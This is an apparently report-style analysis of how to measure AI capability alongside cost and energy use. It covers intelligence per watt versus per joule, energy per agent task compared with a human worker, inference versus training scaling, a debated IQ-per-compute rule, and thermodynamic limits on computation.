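Recent releases are consistent with a rapid fall in cost per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Sol matched OpenAI's September release, GPT-6 Astra, on a broad index of ability at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's price per token was a fifth of Astra's, so the rest of the saving came from how it used tokens.

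Falling inference prices help most with systems that are expensive to run. In the bookkeeping example, system A's cost per attempt must fall from $150 to $82 to match the bookkeeper, which would take about five months if prices fell by a factor of 4 a year. System B would hardly gain, because wages make up $20 of the $21 it costs to make and check each attempt.

These rates apply to work that AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might need much more computation, and that a large share of useful work might require those systems. If the computation needed for the most valuable work quadrupled every year, a fourfold yearly fall in price would leave the cost of that work unchanged. They think such growth is especially likely where people compete. In computer security, for example, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it, so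 each side needs newer models or more computation to keep up with the other.

### Does an unaffordable ability count?

A system's rating on the Levels of AGI scale doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it, a principle that Morris and colleagues call "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Otherwise, they argue, the date of AGI would depend on laws, public attitudes and safety concerns as well as on the technology. They criticise OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work, partly for this reason. A system might be able to do such work for years before anyone allowed it to.

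Their principle is a good answer to people who would wait for mass unemployment before calling anything an AGI, but it doesn't settle whether cost should count. The obstacles they list lie outside the system, while the computation a system needs is a property of the system itself, and testers can measure it before deployment.

The opposing view is that an ability nobody can afford to use changes very little. Ord compares record-breaking but expensive AI to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible, not what is practical. ARC Prize defines AGI partly by efficiency, as a system that can learn any skill a person can "as efficiently as a human can". In some surveys, experts likewise estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than workers.

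For a one-off result worth billions, ability matters far more than cost. Suppose that each attempt to design a certain drug takes $100 million of computation and $400 million of trials, and that one attempt in five succeeds. The cost per success is ($100 million + $400 million)/0.2 = $2.5 billion. If the drug is worth $10 billion, a company that can afford several failures should go ahead. If no team of people could have found the drug, there is no wage bill to compare with the cost. The system also needs to succeed only once, because factories can then make the drug without running the system again. A definition of superhuman AI that excluded this system for being expensive would leave out a very important ability.

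In routine office work, a system can outperform almost every worker and still cost too much to use. Suppose a clerk paid $40 an hour handles an insurance claim in half an hour, for a labor cost of $20, while a system at the 99th percentile of clerks costs $50 per completed claim. An insurer with a million claims a year would pay $30 million more to use the system. It would keep its clerks unless the system's better decisions saved at least $30 a claim. A forecast of job losses based on the percentile alone would therefore be wrong until the price fell.

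Adding a price limit to the definition would fix the second case, but it would make the label unstable. With a limit of $5,000 per puzzle, o3's large run would have qualified in December 2024, failed in March 2025 and qualified again in December 2025, even though its answers never changed. It is better to define ability without a price limit and publish the cost next to it, as ARC Prize does when it plots scores against cost. A drug company and an insurer can then apply different price limits to the same result.

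## How to measure capability per unit of energy

The energy a computer used on a task is an attractive number to publish next to a percentile because it is a physical quantity that stays fixed afterwards, whereas a seller can change a price overnight. The difficulties are deciding how to combine the two numbers and which equipment to include in the energy count.

### Intelligence per watt

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI proposed a single combined number. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, divide a model's average accuracy by its average power draw while it answers:

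intelligence per watt = average accuracy / average power in watts.

The researchers wanted to know how much of the data centres' work could move to people's own computers. They tested more than 20 "local" models, which use at most 20 billion parameters for each token, on eight chips from desktop computers and data centres. The roughly one million queries comprised 500,000 real messages to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 multiple-choice exam questions.

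The team marked every answer right or wrong. They checked exam and reasoning answers against reference answers. Chat messages rarely have one correct answer, so a language model compared each local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, and the local reply was marked right if it was judged at least as good. The chat results therefore don't compare the local models with people. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another, and if it was Qwen3-235B, the model was judging its own replies.

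At least one of the local models answered correctly on 88.7% of the queries. Matching that score in practice would require always knowing which model to ask. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered about 71% correctly. Pooling models raises the score even if they have no skill. If 20 programs guessed at random on questions with ten options, at least one would be right 1 − 0.9^20 = 88% of the time. Real models do much better than guessing, and under 4% of the queries were multiple choice, but someone who runs a single model should expect the lower figure of about 71%.

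Intelligence per watt rose 5.3 times in two years. The last column below is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt, which gives the power draw:

| Year | Best local model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

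Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a 3.1-fold gain in accuracy per unit of power to better models and a 1.7-fold gain to better chips. These factors match the rise in accuracy (71.3/23.2) and the fall in power (293/171). On these queries, higher accuracy can multiply the ratio by at most another 1.4, because accuracy is already 71.3%.

The team also ran the same models on local and data-centre chips, one query at a time. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max, and SambaNova's SN40L delivered up to 1.8 times as much. The gaps in accuracy per joule were wider, 1.6 to 2.3 times for the B200 and 6.5 to 7.4 times for the SN40L, because the data-centre chips also finished sooner.

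### Why watts can mislead

A model that is right 90% of the time at 300 watts scores 0.90/300 = 0.0030 per watt, and one that is right 45% of the time at 100 watts scores 0.45/100 = 0.0045 per watt. The second model's score is 50% higher even though it is wrong more often than right.

The ratio also leaves out time. If the first model takes 10 seconds per question and the second takes 60, they use 3,000 and 6,000 joules per question. The second model then uses twice as much energy and is half as accurate.

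This reversal occurs in the study's own data. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 multi-step tasks at a computer's command line:

| | Eight Nvidia H100 chips | Apple M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Power | 1,151 W | 295 W |
| Time per task | 2.0 s | 22.3 s |
| Energy per task | 2,300 J | 6,580 J |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00035 | 0.00127 |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.000173 | 0.000057 |

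The Apple chip is 3.7 times better per watt, but the Nvidia system is 3.0 times better per joule. The per-joule comparison is the right one for electricity costs.

Batching, which means processing many users' queries at once, can reduce the energy used per query while lowering accuracy per watt. When the B200 handled 64 queries together instead of one, its power rose from 255 to 883 watts, while the energy per query for one model fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. Accuracy per watt fell by more than two-thirds even though each query used over 90% less energy, so an operator who tried to maximise intelligence per watt would turn batching off.

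Reducing a chip's power can increase its energy use. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) lowered the power limit on each of a server's two main chips from 400 to 300 watts. On mathematics problems, the server became 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token, though the lower limit saved a little energy when the server handled several chats at once. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) describes a small model that drew only 124 watts but used 3,590 joules per prompt, 36 times as much as the model that used the least energy. The small model reasoned at length before answering and took 29 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other model.

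Watts matter where power or heat is strictly limited, as in a phone. Joules are better for most other purposes, but accuracy per joule can favour a bad system. A program that guesses at random on ten-option questions gets 10% right and uses almost no energy, so it would have a higher ratio than any language model.

The reciprocal of accuracy per joule is the energy used per correct answer. This is the same as the cost per completed task, but measured in energy instead of money and assuming that checking answers takes no energy. It is therefore equally unhelpful for questions that a system always gets wrong.

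### Energy at fixed capability

*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of coding systems, treats the energy needed for "sufficient task performance" as the relevant criterion for choosing a model. Testers can define sufficient performance as a percentile, then look for the least energy needed to reach it. This prevents low energy use from making up for poor work.

For a task t and a percentile p of a stated reference population, let q(t, p) be the score that p% of those people fall below. Let c be one way of running the system, including the chip, the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts. Let s(t, c) be the resulting score and e(t, c) the average energy per completed task, including failed attempts and checking. Energy at fixed capability is then

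E(t, p) = the smallest e(t, c) among all c for which s(t, c) ≥ q(t, p).

If no way of running the system reaches the required score, E is undefined and the system fails the task, no matter how little energy it uses. This measure was created for this report and is not an established standard.

Three of the models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran on the B200 show how it works. Dividing accuracy by accuracy per joule gives the energy per query:

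| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy per joule | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 0.000087 | 6,600 J |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 0.000059 | 11,800 J |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.3% | 0.000068 | 10,500 J |

Nobody gave these queries to a sample of people, so the human scores here are hypothetical: 55% correct for the median adult, 70% at the 90th percentile and 85% at the 99th. If the task is one pass through the queries, Qwen3-8B reaches the median with the least energy, at 6,600 joules per query. Only GPT-OSS-120B reaches the 90th percentile, using 10,500 joules per query, and none of the three models reaches the 99th. Ranking the models by accuracy per joule would put Qwen3-8B first whichever percentile was required.

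A percentile definition can include this measure as a separate clause. For example, a system might have to reach the 90th percentile of practising accountants on 80% of the task battery, using no more than 500 watt-hours per completed task. A tester comparing two systems' total energy use should count only the energy spent on tasks that both pass. Otherwise a system could look efficient because it failed the hardest tasks.

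Nobody can try every way of running a system, so a published figure is only the lowest energy found so far. Better software or chips may reduce it, down to the physical limit. Measuring E at a single threshold also doesn't show how far a system exceeds that threshold, so it is best to publish E at several percentiles, such as the 50th, 90th and 99th.

### What a chat message uses

Developers began to publish energy figures for ordinary queries in 2025. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, list three of them:

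- Google gave 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) for the median text prompt to its Gemini model. This includes cooling and idle machines but not training.
- Microsoft Research gave a median of 0.31 watt-hours, also for inference alone.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an "average" ChatGPT query in a blog post, without explaining what the figure covered.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its daily energy use.

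A median is a poor guide to total energy use, because a few very large requests can account for most of it. In Garland and Heneghan's model of an Australian university, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical published figure by the number of prompts would underestimate the university's present use by a factor of about 3.4. Some of the error comes from using a typical request instead of the mean, and some from the extra model calls that a single prompt can trigger. Their model leaves out training, chip manufacture and users' own devices.

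Estimates can also be too high. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that calculations overstate the energy per query by 4 to 20 times when they leave out batching and other standard ways of running models efficiently.

### What a long task uses

An agent can call a model dozens of times for a single request, and it rereads its earlier work at each step. The published figures for such work cover a very wide range:

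- Luo and colleagues measured a whole server while a 27-billion-parameter model worked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix faults in real software. The average was 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, per task. This leaves out training and the cooling of the building. Readings from the two main chips alone would have missed about 44% of the energy.
- *AgentStop* (2026) used the same test on a consumer device, with a model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and measured about 3 watt-hours per failed run. According to Luo and colleagues, it metered only the device's processors.
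- Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed one engineer's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over ten weeks. One method of calculation gave about 250 kilowatt-hours and another about 10, or 330 and 13 watt-hours for each of 752 requests. The higher estimate leaves out training, idle capacity and network traffic.
- In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that his own Claude Code prompts used about 150 watt-hours each, with a range of 60 to 290. The figure leaves out his laptop.

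The first two figures differ by a factor of almost 280. Some of the gap probably comes from how few parameters the model in *AgentStop* uses per token, and some from what the researchers metered. The server also handled requests one at a time, without batching. This and the time spent waiting for tools to run partly explain why agent work on that server took 63 times as much energy per token as a busy chat service.

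The two systems may also have differed in capability. The agent in *AgentStop* solved 18.8% of the tasks. If successful runs used as much energy as failed ones, it needed 3/0.188 = 16 watt-hours per task solved. That is very little, but it does not show how much energy the unsolved tasks would take to solve. Luo and colleagues give no success rate, so we cannot convert their 830 watt-hours into energy per solved task.

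Outsiders have to calculate the energy use of commercial agents because Anthropic publishes no energy figures for its models. The two calculations by Vartziotis and colleagues differ mainly in how they treat stored text that the model rereads, which made up 94.8% of all tokens. The low estimate counts no energy for this rereading, while the high one counts some at every step. Nobody has checked either method against measured energy use for such long texts. Counting some energy for rereading is more realistic, but the true figure could be well below 250 kilowatt-hours.

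Other estimates appear to disagree because they cover different amounts of work. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) scales up published chatbot figures to estimate the energy used by Couch's own Claude Code sessions. The Climate Brink reports his result as 41 watt-hours for a median session, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's. Couch's session involved 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's about ten million, so both work out to roughly 60 to 70 watt-hours per million tokens.

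### How much energy does a person use?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) calls brains by far the most energy-efficient computers known and notes that the largest supercomputer draws over a million times as much power. This comparison covers only power, not how much work either one does.

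In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) compares energy per word instead. People speak about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 a second, so a 20-watt brain uses 20/3.3 = 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on data-centre chips used less than that. However, this advantage depends on processing many requests together (batching). Assuming two tokens per word, the server that Luo and colleagues tested used about 1.8 joules per word when running a busy chat service and about 60 when solving mathematics problems one at a time.

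Energy per word is also a poor measure when the machine writes far more words than the person. The same server used 313 kilojoules per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition that gives contestants three hours for 15 problems. A contestant's brain uses 14 kilojoules in the 12 minutes available per problem, and the whole body, at about 100 watts, uses 72. A contestant who solves a problem in that time therefore uses less energy than this model did, though few people can solve most AIME problems.

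Some comparisons count individual operations. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt, more than most of the 170 AI chips in a survey. This estimate treats a signal crossing a synapse as equivalent to one multiplication. Chiel and colleagues warn that the brain's true efficiency may be difficult to determine because biological computing is analogue.

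For whole tasks, the result depends on which of a person's energy needs count. Suppose that an engineer takes an hour to fix a fault in some software, works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, and is the only worker in a household. Olin-Ammentorp puts the energy cost of learning at the whole body's 100 watts, so 25 years of growing up takes about 22,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as training a model with 10 billion parameters. Ostrovsky puts an American household's use at 29 kilowatt-hours a day. The engineer's hour then costs:

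| What counts | Energy for one hour of work |
|---|---|
| The brain during that hour | 20 Wh |
| The whole body during that hour | 100 Wh |
| The body all year, including nights and weekends | 438 Wh |
| The same, plus a share of 25 years' upbringing | 712 Wh |
| The same, plus the household's energy use | about 6,000 Wh |

If an agent fixes the fault at its first attempt, using the 830 watt-hours that Luo and colleagues measured for the whole server, the engineer uses less energy by every count except the last. Measuring only the two main chips would lower the agent's figure to 464 watt-hours, and the agent would then also use less energy than the engineer when the engineer's upbringing is counted. Adding 20% for the building's cooling would raise the whole-server figure to about 1,000 watt-hours.

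A fair comparison that counts the energy used to raise the engineer should also count the energy used to train the model. But training energy can be divided among any number of copies of the model, while an upbringing produces only one worker. If training used 1,000 times as much energy as the upbringing and the copies completed a billion tasks, it would add only 22 watt-hours per task. Food energy and electricity are also not quite equivalent, because producing either one takes more energy than it delivers.

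The published comparison most favourable to AI counts human emissions very broadly. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, found that AI systems cause 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page of text than human writers. They assigned each writer a share of an average person's yearly emissions, based on the hours spent writing. Those emissions include transport, heating and all other sources, most of which would continue if an AI wrote the page instead.

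*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* contrasts this view of AI as a greener substitute for human work with studies that focus on AI's own growing footprint. Both can be right because they answer different questions. Someone asking whether giving a job to AI will reduce total energy use should count only what changes, such as the worker's commute and office computer. The engineer still eats and heats a home, so the agent's 830 watt-hours could mostly add to the total. The wider boundary is useful for comparing the energy a society needs to raise and support a worker with the energy it needs to build and run a machine that can do the same job.

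## How much capability additional compute and energy buy

The energy a system uses to reach a fixed level of capability doesn't measure its scalability, meaning how much it improves when given more energy. Suppose systems C and D both perform at the 90th percentile of practising accountants, using 100 watt-hours per completed task. With 1,000 watt-hours each, they can reason for longer and check more of their work, and C rises to the 92nd percentile while D rises to the 99th.

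Near the 100th percentile, a small change in percentile can reflect a large change in performance, so a slope is easier to interpret in human standard deviations. If accountants' scores follow a bell curve, system C moved from 1.28 to 1.41 standard deviations above the average accountant, a gain of about 0.12 for ten times the energy. System D moved from 1.28 to 2.33, a gain of about 1.04. If each further tenfold increase in energy gave system C the same gain, it would need nearly 300 million times its original energy to reach the 99th percentile. That is about 29 gigawatt-hours per task, roughly the electricity that 2,700 American households use in a year.

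People have a slope too, because they do better work when they have more time and money. METR (2026) proposes comparing the two slopes through an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent still matches or beats people who have the same budget. METR thinks that on most tasks today agents win at low budgets and people win at high ones. Suppose that people score 20 points on an open-ended engineering problem with a budget of $10, and gain 20 points each time the budget grows tenfold:

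| Agent | Score with $10 | Points gained per tenfold budget | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Better start | 55 | 10 | about $32,000 |
| Steeper slope | 50 | 15 | $10 million |

Starting five points higher roughly triples the horizon, while gaining five more points with each tenfold increase in budget multiplies it by a thousand. But METR warns that the horizon becomes unstable when the two slopes are close, because a small error in either slope then moves the crossing point a long way.

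Real models differ in how much they gain from each additional token, and the difference depends on the task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much computation to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service work, the smaller model gained more per token, possibly because the work was easy enough for the smaller model to do well.

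### Intelligence as a logarithm

According to an argument that circulated online in 2026, the intelligence of AI systems in general grows with the logarithm of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would then add the same amount of intelligence.

The argument starts from test results. As developers train models with more effective compute, the success rate on a given test follows a logistic curve, an S shape that is steepest in the middle. Most tests go from 10% to 90% over half an order of magnitude to two orders, with an average of about one. If p is the chance of success, C the effective compute used in training and C₅₀ the amount that gives a 50% chance, this average curve is

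p / (1 − p) = (C / C₅₀)^1.91.

The exponent comes from the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which rise from 1/9 to 9 over one order of magnitude. That is a factor of 81, or about 10^1.91.

Psychologists use the same curve for questions in some IQ tests. A person's chance of answering a typical question correctly goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, although some questions take 25 points and others 70 or more. Matching the two curves gives about 50 IQ points per order of magnitude of training compute. The argument's proponent calls this a guess and gives a range of 25 to 100.

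On the usual IQ scale, the 99th percentile is at about 135 and the 99.9th at about 146. The difference is 11.5 points, or 0.23 orders of magnitude at the central guess, and 10^0.23 is about 1.7. The other steps work the same way:

| Step | IQ points | Compute needed at 25 points per tenfold | At 50 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median to 99th percentile | 35 | 25 times | 5 times | 2.2 times |
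| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 11.5 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| IQ 100 to IQ 1000 | 900 | 10³⁶ times | 10¹⁸ times | 10⁹ times |

If the argument is right, a system near the top of the human range needs little more compute to pass nearly everyone, but it needs an enormous amount more to go very far beyond people. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, reaching IQ 1000 would take 18 years at the central guess.

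These figures are for training. Developers who train a model with ten times the compute usually spend part of the increase on a larger model and part on more text. If model size and the amount of text grow by the same factor, the model becomes √10, or about 3.2, times larger, and each token it produces takes about 3.2 times as much computation. With the same split, the step from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile would add only about 30% to the computation per token.

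A logarithm can make large practical gains look small. By the formula above, ten times the compute raises a 1% success rate on a task to 45%, and a 90% success rate to 99.9%.

### Doubts about the IQ figures

One reader objected that the curves reflect how people design tests. Nobody publishes a test that models have already mastered, and designers choose questions so that scores don't reach the maximum too soon. A test with a fixed maximum must also show diminishing returns near the top. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. The proponent replied that the curves are symmetrical only when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which makes that scale the simplest description. This reply reasonably supports the choice of scale, but it gives much less support to the figure of 50 points, which depends on the spread of difficulty that the designers chose.

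Another reader pointed to distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. Under the rule, a model half the size, trained with about a quarter of the compute, should score around 30 points lower. Distilled models do not seem nearly that much worse than their larger counterparts. The proponent noted that Claude Opus 5 scored 130 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 113 on one set of unpublished IQ questions, a gap of 17 points. The proponent accepts that distillation breaks the rule, because a small model learns more from each example when a large one supplies the answers.

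The same testing project gives a direct estimate of the slope. The best models went from about IQ 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, this slope is less than half the central guess, and going from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile would take about four to six times as much compute. The proponent treats the measured rate as a lower bound, since a model with uneven abilities gains some early and others late, which makes its overall score rise more slowly. That explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by measuring the curve for individual questions on both people and models.

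The rule also fits people badly. It implies that the 90 points between IQ 55 and IQ 145 correspond to a 60-fold difference in effective compute. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use, so most of the difference between people must come from something else.

The figure of IQ 1000 has a more basic problem. IQ is a ranking, and with eight billion people alive, the top rank is at about IQ 195. Higher numbers need another meaning, and the proponent suggests one similar to a chess rating, in which a mind 100 points ahead reliably wins any contest of intelligence. However, the two ways of scoring IQ are known to agree only between about 70 and 145, and 1000 is 20 times as far above the average as 145 is. The 1.7-fold figure stays close to the range where IQ has an established meaning, so it deserves more trust than the figure of 18 orders of magnitude, though both rest on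 the same guess.

### Training once or thinking every time

Developers can use additional compute at three stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers. Inference compute lets the finished model reason for longer on each task.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME mathematics problems, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart, covering the training of o1 and o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88%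 over a 10,000-fold increase, which is consistent with this estimate.

Earlier researchers had estimated that it takes about 1,000 times more inference to match the gain from 100 times more training. Combining this with the charts, Ord made what he calls an educated guess about the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4:

| Where the compute goes | Increase needed for one such jump |
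|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100 times |
| Inference | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling up reinforcement learning has still improved models for little extra compute, because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that gains for so little extra compute were nearly over.

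Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much a few points on a company's charts can show. It cites a study in which one method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of another, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget. The factor of 10,000 is therefore best read as describing two early models. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, where a model can solve a task at all, adding inference often works better than adding reinforcement learning.

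Ruiloba Portilla's more recent data support the idea that more computation at inference can make up for less in training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match their score. He reports that saving one order of magnitude in training requires 1.4 orders more inference, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders. The difference in energy is probably smaller still. If the less-trained models were also 3.2 times smaller, each token would take less computation, and total inference computation would rise only about 4.5 times.

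Whether extra training or extra inference uses less energy depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose training takes 10 gigawatt-hours and each task takes 100 watt-hours. A developer can get the same improvement from ten times the training, with no change in energy per task, or from 14 times the inference. The first option adds 90 gigawatt-hours once, and the second adds 1,300 watt-hours to every task, so extra training uses less energy overall only if the model performs more than about 69 million tasks. A laboratory that wants one proof would therefore use less energy by increasing inference, while a company with a billion customer requests would use less by increasing training.

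This reasoning also changes what developers train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts about 6 × N × D operations to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, plus a number of operations proportional to N for each attempt at a problem. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes as much computation to train as one with 25 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, but the smaller model can make four attempts with the computation the larger one uses for one. The paper finds that when the computation for attempts is included, the best choice is consistently a small model trained on far more text than the usual rules recommend. Developers already seem to be moving that way, since models in Ruiloba Portilla's data shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size those rules would give.

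### How far extra inference goes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run agents on much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. In its computer security tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends these tests to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

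When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon on security tasks (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) rose from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon grew sevenfold for 20 times the budget, so each hour of it required almost three times as many tokens. AISI also finds that newer models gain more from a larger budget. The gain is clearly larger in hours, since another recent model went only from 40 minutes to 4 hours. But that is still a sixfold increase, so much of the newer models' advantage may come from a higher starting point.

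*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may stop improving because the test gives it no useful way to use more compute. The paper recommends publishing capability as a function of inference compute. It also finds that newer models improve on older ones mainly by completing harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens.

Some of the apparent return to more thinking comes from models doing longer tasks, which take more compute. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's pay does. Past a certain length, each further gain takes more and more compute. More capable models reach that point at longer task lengths. Before that point, a task twice as long takes twice the energy, so the energy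 per hour of human work replaced stays the same.

AISI's data on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens are partly consistent with this. The tokens needed rose in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. At a power of 1, a task 60 times as long takes 60 times the tokens. But AISI also gives a rule of thumb that rises much faster: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. If the rule of thumb is closer to the truth, long projects will take far more energy per hour of work replaced than short ones. AISI had not yet published the full analysis behind either figure.

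### Ten times a year

How quickly any of these slopes turns into progress depends on how fast compute grows. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors for effective compute, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, and round the result down to 10. The factors have different effects on energy:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Effect on the energy for a given task | IQ points per year, at 50 per tenfold |
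|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3 | cuts it to about a third | 24 |
| Better hardware, per dollar | 1.5 | cuts it only if chips also do more per joule | 9 |
| More investment | 2.5 | none | 20 |

Better algorithms are the only factor certain to save energy. A chip can become cheaper without using less electricity, and investment buys more chips, which all need power. If spending stopped growing, better algorithms and cheaper chips would still add about 33 points a year under the logarithmic rule.

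Total energy use can therefore rise steeply while the energy per task falls. Better hardware and more investment together multiply raw computation by 3.75 each year. The chips' share of the rise in intelligence per watt implies that computation per joule grows by a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. At that rate, total energy use would grow by a factor of 2.9 a year.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much capability the growth in effective compute will add. Ten years at this rate would bring ten equal steps in capability if each step takes ten times the compute, or multiply capability by 10 billion if it grows in proportion to compute. They note that scores on many tests have recently risen faster and faster, but the objection about how people design tests applies to that evidence too. Ord favours the pessimistic reading. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he describes steady gains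 from exponentially growing inputs and argues that the inputs cannot keep growing this way.

### The Landauer limit

Better chips can reduce the energy per task only so far. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists often give it as 0.018 electronvolts (eV), an electronvolt being the energy that an electron gains from one volt. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. To add two numbers and keep only the sum, for example, a computer has to discard information about the originals.

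Chips still operate well above the Landauer limit. A graphics processor from 2021 used about 100 watts to switch transistors about 10¹⁹ times a second. That is about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch, or about 3,500 times the limit.

### Is the brain near the limit?

People have disputed how close the human brain comes to the physical limit of energy efficiency because the answer affects how far machines could surpass us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit. Jacob Cannell replied that it is within about one order of magnitude of what is practical for a machine of its size. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second on about 10 watts, and that the operations and the wiring would each need up to about a watt even in an ideal design.

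*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* challenges the costs behind that estimate:

| Operation | Cannell's minimum | The rebuttal's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit reliably | about 1 eV | about 0.02 eV |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers | about 6,000 eV | less than 0.32 eV |
| Moving a bit one nanometre | 0.1 to 1 eV | none |

Cannell argued that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier to keep heat from flipping it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* answers that a machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit. Cannell's energy figure for multiplication assumes analogue signals like those in the brain, which need many charged particles to represent one number precisely, but a machine could multiply digitally. Data can also travel any distance without using energy, as it would on a hard drive drifting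 through space.

In the comments, Cannell said he meant only conventional computers, which lose a bit's energy when they erase it, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle be far more energy-efficient, but he doubts they will be practical soon. He compares a gain of six orders of magnitude to the whole advance from the Intel 286 to a modern graphics card, which took 40 years.

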